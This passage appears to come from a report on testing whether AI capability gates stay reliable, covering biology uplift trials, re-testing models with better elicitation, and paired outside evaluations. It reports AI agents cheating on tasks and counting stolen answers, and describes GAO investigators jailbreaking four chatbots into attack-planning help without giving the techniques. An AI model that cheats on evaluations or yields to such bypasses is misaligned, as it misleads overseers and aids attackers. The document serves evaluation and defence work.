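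Something similar happened in software development. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers as one where access to AI did not improve performance. Hong and colleagues include it among trials whose results were surprising given the benchmarks.

The laboratory result may have been weak because practical skill is hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If that skill is the obstacle, models that know more biology may not help novices much.

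In November 2026, a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND pointed to another cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on DNA assembly, the only one of the five tasks that this group completed less often than the internet group. The task begins with planning that needs only a computer.

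According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 participants who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. In their last attempt, 27 used a wrong combination of materials and 4 more used the wrong method. The original analysis made practical skill look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 participants as having chosen correctly, though many of them had also requested wrong materials. Twelve participants succeeded, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

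The 41% is an upper estimate, since people who planned badly might have failed at the practical work too. The reanalysis also covers only the AI group. Participants with only the internet may have made just as many planning mistakes, and Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates. So the reanalysis helps explain why AI help was disappointing, but it does not change the comparison between the groups.

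The cause of a weak result affects how long the result stays useful. A weak result caused by bad advice is little evidence about a model that gives good advice, but one caused by a lack of manual skill would probably hold for longer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts, so they think future trials could find more uplift.

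The wrong advice is also a reason to be wary of the tests behind many gates. Active Site chose its models partly for their strong scores on benchmarks of protocols and DNA assembly, yet those models misled novices at a closely related step, before any practical skill was involved.

### How developers had rated the models

The trial does not correspond to a single gate, because participants could switch freely between models that developers had rated differently. Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 and released it under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter safety designation. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own uplift trials contributed to this decision. OpenAI had placed o3 just below its High threshold. Google DeepMind had published biology scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without stating a threshold.

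The weak laboratory result is compatible with OpenAI's judgement of o3. If it conflicts with any of these ratings, it conflicts with Anthropic's flag of Opus 4. That flag may have overstated how much the model could help a novice, but there is little evidence even for that.

Vaccaro and colleagues list the results of Anthropic's trials. People who drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon scored 2.5 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, a significant difference. The ratio for the smaller Sonnet 4 was 1.7, which was not significant. In a trial about reconstructing a virus, the ratio for Opus 4 was 1.82, so the same model can have quite different ratios on different tasks.

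Comparing 2.5 with the laboratory trial's 1.4, again on a logarithmic scale, gives a *z* of about 1.75 if Anthropic's figure is treated as having no error. The figure certainly had some error, which would lower *z*, but Vaccaro and colleagues could find no published sample size for it. The difference between the two results is therefore not statistically significant, even before allowing for the difference between scoring a written plan and watching somebody work in a laboratory. A flag may also be a precaution, and a trial that does not rule out a 2.6-fold effect does not prove the precaution unnecessary.

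Even clear evidence of overstatement would not have shown decay, because the Active Site trial covers only one summer. To detect a change in a gate's error rates, researchers could use this trial as the baseline, but they would need a comparable result from another date for models of similar capability.

### Users, models and controls that change

An uplift trial measures what its participants got from a model, which can be much less than the model could provide. On two of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, the models alone scored 0.49 and 0.61, while novices working with AI scored only 0.25 and 0.42. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend a third condition in which the AI works alone. If the AI does much better alone than with a novice, the novice's technique is probably lowering the result.

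It isn't clear that this happened in the Active Site laboratory. Some participants barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. Yet participants who used AI more did not succeed more often in cell culture. More use may not help without better technique, and everyone had only four hours of training.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, mostly in the United States, about such problems in July and August 2025. One, who worked at an AI company, said that a complete beginner might get little from a model but succeed with it after six months of learning. Another complained that people confuse how well users can apply a model now with how well they might apply it a few years after release. A trial with today's novices measures how well they can use the model now, but a developer deciding on a release also needs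 to know how well people might use it later.

Models can also change during a study. According to METR's post, four new frontier models launched during the Active Site trial. Participants in the AI group received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The whole group received each model at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group stayed fair. However, the result describes a changing set of models and barely tests the ones added late.

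Developers may also alter a model without changing its name. One practitioner saw more and more refusals from what was supposedly the same model after an update had removed access to the earlier version. The practitioner warned that researchers running a three-month study could unknowingly compare different products. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee access to a fixed, identified version throughout a trial.

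The control group is harder to keep constant. AI is now part of search engines and other everyday tools, so an "internet only" group no longer represents how people normally work. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported using some AI to help them study. Excluding them did not change the conclusions.

If each new trial lets the control group use last year's AI, the measured uplift may look small every time while people's total ability keeps rising. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. Anthropic's suggestion of comparing against a world with only the AI models of 2023 avoids this problem in principle. However, researchers would have to recreate that world for the control group, and participants would still have habits learned from newer models.

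Finally, a trial covers only the scenario its designers chose. Active Site gave participants an equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so the trial did not test whether novices could obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. It also does not show how much AI would help a team of experts design something new. The post for METR describes trials with such teams as substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

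### A trial every six months

Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while a laboratory trial takes months. METR's post therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, each covering several models. Developers would keep using quick benchmarks for each release, and the trials would check whether those benchmarks still indicated what people could do with the models.

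The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model costs relatively little. Staff time is a greater constraint, because four people needed more than a year of concentrated work to set up and run the trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would use completed trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores:

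*U* = β₁*BM*₁ + β₂*BM*₂ + … + β*ₙBMₙ*

Here *U* is the predicted uplift, each *BM* is a benchmark score, and each β is that score's weight, estimated from past trials. A developer could predict a new model's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction crosses a set limit.

The same equation could help reveal decay. If developers began training their models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, for example, new trials would increasingly find less uplift than the equation predicted. The gap between prediction and result is therefore more informative than the uplift itself, which should change as models improve. However, the equation needs many more trial results than benchmarks, or its weights can fit almost any set of results. Trials will also cover only some models, which may not be typical.

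Small trials would make even a large shift in uplift hard to detect. With success rates near 6.6% and 77 people per group, the uplift measured in two successive trials would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to stand out from chance. If the new trial also included an older model, researchers could compare the old and new models directly, with people recruited at the same time, and a difference of about 8 points would be enough. Developers would need to keep the older model available for this.

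Trials may need to be larger still if the forecasters are right. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted a median success rate with AI of 7% in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the rate without AI stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the original size would have about a one in four chance of detecting the 2030 effect. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 510 people per group. Measuring progress through intermediate steps, as Active Site did, could reveal smaller gains, provided the team chooses those measures before the trial.

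The timetable also depends on the developer being able to respond to a bad result. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can strengthen its safeguards months after release. The post for METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. But if a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so any trial would have to come before release.

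## Re-testing earlier models with later elicitation methods

A developer can also check a gate without recruiting participants, by repeating the gate's test on a model the gate has already cleared. Testers keep an exact copy of the model, wait until they have better prompts, tools or a larger computing budget, and run the same tasks again. If the score now reaches the threshold, the gate would no longer clear the model. Because the model has not changed, any real difference in the score comes from how the testers used it.

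A re-test is independent evidence only if someone other than the gate's operator chooses the new methods. A developer can learn a good deal from re-testing its own model, but it still has reason to want a low score.

Re-testing archived models also reduces the problem of leaked test questions. A model whose training has ended cannot learn answers that appear online afterwards, though it might still find them if its new tools include web search.

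### Separating the model from the method

A test score can be written as the sum of four parts:

score(*m*, *v*) = *C*(*m*) + *G*(*v*) + *I*(*m*, *v*) + noise

Here *C*(*m*) is the capability of model *m*, and *G*(*v*) is the gain from elicitation method *v*. The interaction, *I*(*m*, *v*), is how much more or less than usual *m* gains from *v*. The noise is chance variation between runs.

Separating these parts requires a small table of scores rather than a single score. In this invented example, the gate flags any model that scores 50 or more.

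| Model | Method of 2024 | Method of 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, released in 2024 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| B, released in 2025 | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| C, released in 2026 | 45 | 70 | 25 |

If the tester treats the 2024 scores as the models' capabilities and model A as the reference, *G* is 10 points and the interaction is 5 for B and 15 for C. These figures only describe differences between scores, since all three models may be able to do more than either method brings out. But the choice of method affects both the decisions and the apparent trend. The 2024 method clears every model, while the 2026 method flags B and C. Progress seems to slow from 15 points per generation to 10 with the 2024 method, but holds steady at 20 with the 2026 method.

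The interaction, which is the difference between two gains, is noisier than any single score. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, a gain has a standard error of about 4.2 points and a difference between two gains has a standard error of 6. Model C's extra 15 points are therefore hard to attribute to chance, but Model B's extra 5 points could easily be noise.

### What a growing or falling gain means

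If the gain from the later elicitation method grows from one model generation to the next, the older method increasingly understates newer models. This may be because stronger models make better use of tools, in which case the old method would always have understated a model as strong as C, and the gate has not decayed. Or newer models may do worse on the old test at the same level of capability, perhaps because developers have trained them to refuse questions like those in the test, which would mean the gate has decayed. A tester can distinguish the two by comparing an old large model with a new small one that scores about the same under the best available method. If the new model gains much more, capability alone does not explain the difference.

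A falling gain may mean that newer models no longer need special handling. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 cope better with poorly written prompts, which is some evidence for this. The gain also shrinks as scores approach the maximum. A model that goes from 90% to 98% gains only 8 points, although it now fails a fifth as often.

If a developer uses its latest methods at every gate, re-testing all its models today will show the largest gains for the oldest, because methods have had longer to improve since those models were first tested. A fairer comparison would re-test each model with the methods available a fixed time after its clearance, such as one year.

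Progress in elicitation does not by itself mean that a gate has decayed. Suppose the developer cleared model B using the best methods available in 2025, and B reaches 50 only with software written in 2026. The gate's result was correct for what people could do with B in 2025. The clearance no longer holds, and the developer may need to add safeguards, but the gate's error rates have not changed. If the better method already existed in 2025 and the developer did not use it, the gate missed a capability. This is decay only if such omissions have become more common or more serious since the gate was adopted.

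A re-test should therefore include a run with the best methods available on the clearance date. If B scores 35 in the original test, 44 with the best methods of 2025 and 50 with those of 2026, then 9 points of the gain come from poor elicitation at the time and 6 from later progress in elicitation methods.

A low score on the re-test is weaker evidence than a high one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests as giving a lower bound on what a system can do. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of capability, the chance that they detect a model at a distance *d* beyond the threshold is

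*P* = 1 − exp(−*r* × *d*)

where *r* is their sensitivity. With *r* = 0.5, the tests detect a model two units beyond the threshold 63% of the time. Better elicitation that doubles *r* raises this to 86%, so 14% of such models would still pass. The model assumes that tests never credit a system with an ability it lacks, which is too generous to some real tests.

### Meta's cyber tests

The best-documented re-test concerns *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a benchmark from Meta. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) used it to test language models from several developers on tasks that included finding and exploiting flaws in short programs. They concluded from the low scores that the models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. But they had given each model a whole source file and let it reply only with the input that would trigger the flaw, without any reasoning.

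In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, repeated the tests with Naptime, a system that lets a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps, and Naptime checks proposed solutions automatically. The table gives average scores on the buffer overflow tests, in which the model must make a program write past the end of a memory area to produce a result it should never reach.

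| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Bhatt and colleagues originally reported 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo, so this is the rise from 5% to 100% that Barnett and Thiergart cite. With Naptime, the model needed only ten attempts to reach 1.00. The scores include partial credit, and all of Glazunov and Brand's successes with Meta's prompt over repeated attempts were partial.

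With one attempt and Meta's prompt, the four models scored almost the same. With Naptime they ranged from 0.01 to 0.71, so the differences between the models' gains were as important as the average gain. Glazunov and Brand suggest that weaker models struggle to chain many tool calls. But the prompt was also part of the explanation, because it omitted the fact that the program contained a vulnerability to exploit. Adding one sentence with that fact raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

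A second group of tests, on more complex memory errors, shows how a re-test can exaggerate the gain. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with Naptime and 20 attempts. However, Glazunov and Brand had also added software that detects crashes more consistently, which alone raised the one-attempt score with Meta's prompt from 0.16 to 0.32. Some programs also had an unintended flaw that made them much easier to crash, and the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55 after Glazunov and Brand removed it. To measure elicitation, a tester should use the same corrected tasks and grader for both methods.

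Much of the better elicitation was already known, as Glazunov and Brand cite research from 2021 and 2022 on the value of letting models reason at length. The gap is therefore mostly due to methods that Meta's testers could have used. Meta's conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, who must first find the right place to look in a large system. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman writes that the model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta's reasons for ruling them out were wrong.

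### Two disputed scores for AI research

RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, scored so that a weak starting solution gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the model averaged 0.24 on modified versions of four of these tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, the model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test, but METR had previously gotten 0.51 from it on the same four tasks.

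Scores differ by 0.30 between the two testing setups, which is ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic described the difference between the models as within the noise. The newer model would score about 0.54 if it gained as much from METR's setup as the older one did, but the cyber test results make that assumption doubtful.

It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from elicitation. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable to METR's because its internal infrastructure was different. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he says there may have been a good reason. To settle the question, someone would have to run both models in both setups on identical tasks. Both scores were well below the expert level, so the dispute does not show that Anthropic cleared a model it should have flagged.

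Google DeepMind's score for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed even more, and the reason is clearer. It rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed several attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the later RE-Bench score as 0.73. DeepMind simulated a total budget of 32 hours, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and took the best result. For one task, DeepMind used the average instead, because the model could not see its own score and so could not have chosen its best run.

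DeepMind did not flag the model even at the higher score. The company had set its alert threshold above human performance because it expected AI systems to do well on such short, self-contained tasks before they could do research in general. Google also says it sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels, so that if a model stays under the alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. That margin has to cover improvements in elicitation as well as in the models. Changing only the number of attempts moved this score by more than half the distance between the starting solution's score and the expert's.

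### Repeated attempts and larger budgets

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would pass about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Stein-Perlman quotes Anthropic as reasoning that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate fairly easily. He writes that the company gave the model only one attempt per task in its later tests of AI research.

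Whether a model gets one attempt or several can decide a close case. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. It reached the required accuracy in 4 of 30 trials (13%), below the 20% threshold. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 76% of the time. The exact 95% confidence interval for its single-attempt rate runs from about 4% to 31%, which includes the threshold, so the test did not firmly establish that the model was below it even on single attempts.

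If a gate switches from ten attempts to one but doesn't lower its threshold, it becomes less sensitive to the same level of capability. This would be decay in the strict sense, and a later tester could detect it by comparing the scoring rules, even if nobody had kept the old models.

The formula often exaggerates the benefit of more attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. On the corrected memory tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with one Naptime attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, its score with ten would have been about 0.98. The actual score was 0.51, and ten further attempts raised it only to 0.55. The model evidently solved some tasks easily and rarely solved others. Testers should therefore run the extra attempts rather than estimate their results.

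Extra attempts help only if the user can recognise a success and try again after a failure. It is easy to see whether a program has crashed, but a novice with ten conflicting laboratory protocols may not know which one to follow. Someone attacking a live network may not get a second attempt if the first one alerts the defenders.

A budget can allow either more attempts or longer ones, and these may have different effects. On the original memory tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts of up to 16 steps each. Doubling the number of attempts raised the score to 0.68, while doubling their length raised it to 0.76, though both allowed 640 steps in total. Reporting only the total budget would leave out this difference. Testing at several budgets is also useful, because if the score is still rising at the largest one, the tests have not reached the model's limit.

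Specialised software can improve a model's results more than extra attempts can. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 30 attempts at each of four network attack challenges, and the model solved none. In simulations of larger networks, Anthropic connected it to Incalmo, a system that handles the low-level details of an attack. With five attempts at each, the model extracted all the target data in two of three simulations, one of them with 48 machines. The tasks were different, so these results don't directly measure the gain from Incalmo, but a gate based only on the four challenges would have given a very incomplete picture of what the model could do.

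### A newer checkpoint is a different model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network built for practising attacks. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved during its development, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

The newer checkpoint may be more capable than the older one, so its result cannot show how well AISI had elicited the older model or whether the first test underestimated it. In terms of the formula, *C*(*m*) may have changed as well as *G*(*v*).

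The difference could also be due to chance. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer one would occur about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test, one-sided). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 31 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testers can get more from a small number of runs by having the same model attempt the same tasks with both methods and comparing the results task by task. Suppose an old method solves 14 of 40 tasks and a new one solves 21. Treated as two unrelated samples, these results give a one-sided *p* of about 0.09. But suppose the new method solved 9 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 2 that the old one solved. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the new one would be as likely as getting at least 9 heads in 11 coin tosses,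 which happens about 3% of the time. The task-by-task comparison therefore gives considerably stronger evidence of a real gain.

### Keeping old models testable

Re-testing is possible only if someone has kept the model. When developers retire an older version, outside testers lose access to it unless the weights are public. A useful archive contains the weights, the software that runs them, the sampling settings, the original tasks and prompts, and the grader. It should also contain the transcripts of the original test, so later testers can see whether the model failed, refused or merely gave its answer in the wrong format.

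New tools may not work with an old model. Glazunov and Brand wanted to include Mistral's models but left them out because they could not get the multi-step system to work reliably through Mistral's interface. If testers re-test only the models that work well with the new tools, they will overestimate the average gain.

Re-testing also takes a lot of work. METR describes its elicitation procedure as labour-intensive because testers must find and correct failures that a user could easily fix. It hoped that a small, experienced team could complete such an evaluation within a month. A developer with many old models could start with those it uses as references for clearing new models, since errors in assessing a reference model carry over to the models compared with it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent prompting in such comparisons, so the developer should re-test the reference and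 the newer model together.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should fine-tune versions of a model for particular dangerous tasks to see how capable someone could make it. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to this, and its public reports did not make clear whether it had followed through. Fine-tuning can bring out a skill the model already has, but enough of it can also teach a new one, so the tester should record how much data and computing the fine-tuning used. Others can then judge whether an attacker could do the same.

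Developers can reasonably reply that extreme elicitation may not resemble real misuse. Anthropic did not regard the Incalmo results as a sign of immediate harm, because the software did not yet work outside the test scenarios, but called them a foreshadowing of what models might soon do. An amateur is unlikely to build such a system, and a score that only a specialist team can obtain is weak evidence of what amateurs can do. But once someone publishes the software, amateurs can use it too, and the clearance may need to be revised even if the model is the same.

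The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on which users the gate is about. For a gate about amateurs, a re-test should use tools that amateurs can get and operate. The objection is much weaker for a gate about automated AI research, because the likely users are the developer's own engineers, who have the best tools and the largest budgets.

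## Comparing gate results with outside red teams and second evaluators

A re-test has to wait for better methods, but an outside team can give a second opinion sooner by testing the model at about the same time as the developer. Outsiders bring their own ideas about how to use the model, and a flag does not delay their product or raise their costs.

In a paired evaluation, the developer's team and an outside team test the same model for the same capability, and their results are compared item by item. Both teams need the same model snapshot with its safeguards off, the same list of items and the same rule for what counts as a success. Each team should record its results before seeing the other's, because outsiders who have read the developer's report will concentrate on what the developer failed to elicit and so seem better testers than they are. The teams can have different budgets but should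 record them, since a team that works twice as long will probably find more even if the developer's test is sound.

### Counting the disagreements

In a hypothetical example, a cyber gate depends on 40 specific abilities, such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program, and both teams try to get the model to show each one.

| | Outside team finds the ability | Outside team does not |
|---|---|---|
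| Developer finds the ability | 12 | 1 |
| Developer does not | 7 | 20 |

The teams disagree about eight abilities, of which the outsiders found seven and the developer found one. If someone has checked the demonstrations, the model has all eight, so the developer missed seven and the outsiders missed one.

The exact McNemar test checks whether chance could easily produce such a split. Like the task-by-task comparison of two elicitation methods, it treats each disagreement as a coin toss. Eight tosses have 256 equally likely outcomes. Eight of those contain exactly seven heads and one contains eight, so the one-sided *p* is 9/256, or about 0.035. The test leaves out the 32 agreements because they don't indicate which team is better.

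Comparing overall pass rates would lose this information. The developer found 13 of the 40 abilities (33%) and the outsiders found 19 (48%). Fisher's exact test treats these as two unrelated samples and gives a one-sided *p* of about 0.13. It allows for the chance that one team got easier items, although both had the same list.

Pass rates can also hide disagreement completely. If each team had found seven abilities that the other missed, their pass rates would be identical. The McNemar test would not detect this disagreement, because it tests only whether the two pass rates differ. The developer would still have missed seven abilities, so a report should give all four counts.

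A *p* of 0.035 is valid only if someone predicted before the comparison that the outsiders would find more. Otherwise the two-sided value of 0.07 applies. The test also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If one better tool explains all seven of the outsiders' finds, they are closer to one discovery than seven.

Like any other test, this one has little power when the numbers are small. Even if outsiders truly account for three quarters of all disagreements, eight disagreements give only a 37% chance of a significant result, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 23. The test can also treat each model as one pair, made up of the gate's verdict and an outside verdict. It would then need at least five disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance (*p* = 1/32), and collecting those could take years.

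A significant result doesn't mean that the model reaches the threshold, because seven minor skills may not add up to a dangerous capability, though one important skill might be enough. One paired evaluation also can't show decay.

### Capabilities that nobody found

The 20 abilities that neither team found are the least informative part of the table, because the model may lack them or both teams may have failed to elicit them. The model may also have abilities that nobody thought to list.

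When two teams search freely for capabilities, evaluators can use a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch more. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Suppose one team finds 12 capabilities and another finds 10, with 6 in common, so that they have found 16 between them. The second team found half of what the first team found, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. This simple estimate tends to be too high when the numbers are small. Chapman's version corrects for that:

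*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (13 × 11) / 7 − 1 ≈ 19.4

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of capabilities each team found, and *m* is the number both found. The model probably has about 19 capabilities of this kind, so about three remain undiscovered. With a standard error of about 3, a rough 95% interval runs from the 16 already found to about 25.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap:

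| Finds in common | Found by either team | Chapman estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 47 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 |
| 6 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 |

Teams with similar methods tend to find the same things, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the model has 30 capabilities, but both teams use similar prompts and tools that can reveal only 20 of them. If the teams search independently within those 20, they will share about 12 × 10 / 20 = 6 finds. The Chapman estimate is again 19, which implies that three capabilities remain undiscovered, when the true number is 14. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, because both teams find the easy capabilities and miss the hard ones.

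Nobody can detect this problem from two teams' counts alone. With three or more teams or tests, latent class models can account for some of the dependence, but only under further assumptions. It is safer to treat a two-team estimate as a probable minimum and to choose a second team whose methods differ from the first's.

The opposite error occurs when teams divide the work. They then have few findings in common, so the estimate is far too high. Evaluators who want to use the method should agree on some areas that every team searches.

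### What outside tests measure

Many outside tests of AI models test their safeguards. A tester who bypasses them shows that the safeguards can fail and that the model can produce at least the answers it gave. If the gate had already flagged the model, this does not contradict the gate, because the developer added the safeguards on the assumption that the model was capable. If the gate had cleared the model, someone still has to judge whether the answers reach the threshold. A tester who fails to bypass the safeguards learns almost nothing about the model's capability.

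SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the two kinds of finding. SecureBio tested several variants of one checkpoint, including one without biological safeguards, one with only the classifiers (separate screening software) turned off, and versions with all safeguards on. The results without safeguards measure capability. SecureBio found the model highly capable, but the changes from earlier models were mixed and showed no distinct step up.

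That is compatible with OpenAI's decision to rate the model High rather than Critical for biology and chemistry. But it is only weak evidence that the model is below Critical, because high benchmark scores are consistent with either rating. A stronger comparison would need both teams' results on the same items.

SecureBio's most consequential finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, whereas earlier models had refused more often. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. A comparison of only the final results would show no disagreement, so evaluators should also keep the first results.

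SecureBio had only 18 days between receiving access on 26 October and delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It reported its first findings four days after receiving access. The UK AI Security Institute also tested capability, but its runs on a simulated network measured hacking.

#### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers, and published the results on 18 November. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with little knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Each test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after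 24 working hours without any.

GAO investigators' prewritten prompts failed on all four chatbot platforms. The investigators then improvised, using common techniques that GAO has not disclosed, and got usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked the information by consulting experts and visiting suggested locations. GAO judged the attack plans "largely viable", but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they contained errors such as inaccurate maps.

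These tests mainly measured safeguards, but they also gave some evidence of capability, since the models evidently had information that experts considered usable. GAO had no control group, so the tests give no estimate of uplift. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over ordinary internet searches, and GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Anthropic's capability thresholds also don't cover conventional explosives or physical attacks on a power grid, so the tests could not have contradicted its gates directly.

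MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for comparing platforms. Even if the four tests were a random sample of such attempts, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. But one success shows that a bypass is possible, and GAO got one on every platform.

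OpenAI and GAO scored the same test material differently and reached different conclusions. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and, Brinsa reports, judged that only three (about 1%) fell short of its current policy. GAO assessed what a person could do with the whole conversation. Both assessments could be correct, because a series of individually acceptable answers may still add up to a plan. OpenAI also argued that the report did not always distinguish ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. A paired evaluation would need to settle in advance whether to score single responses or whole conversations, and how to separate the model's contributions from the investigators'.

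No one can match the GAO results to a particular developer's gate, because GAO did not reveal which platform produced which results. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asks for more detail so that it can reproduce the results.

#### Gray Swan's tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. In early December 2026 it contained 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan says the tracker covers "harmful capabilities", but the chemical and biological benchmarks measure safeguards, by the chance that one attempt to bypass them succeeds. Another benchmark measures behaviour, specifically how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

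| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rates of the three models, yet OpenAI rates its biological and chemical capability as High. So a low rate in the middle two columns is not evidence that a model lacks the capability, and a high rate does not show that a gate missed a capability.

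The rates can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 24 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are rarely independent, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

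*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, expresses the same kind of result as a cost. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. Breaking the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A cost is easier than a break rate to compare with an attacker's resources, but both measure safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

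A model that cheats often can get very different gate scores depending on whether the scorer counts stolen answers, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tracker's cheating rates can therefore help evaluators decide which gate results to check for this problem, even though they don't measure the capability itself. The highest rate iAfrica gives is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Findings about safeguards can go out of date even if nobody discovers a new way around them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that SecureBio tests regularly because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

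### Shared tools and chosen scope

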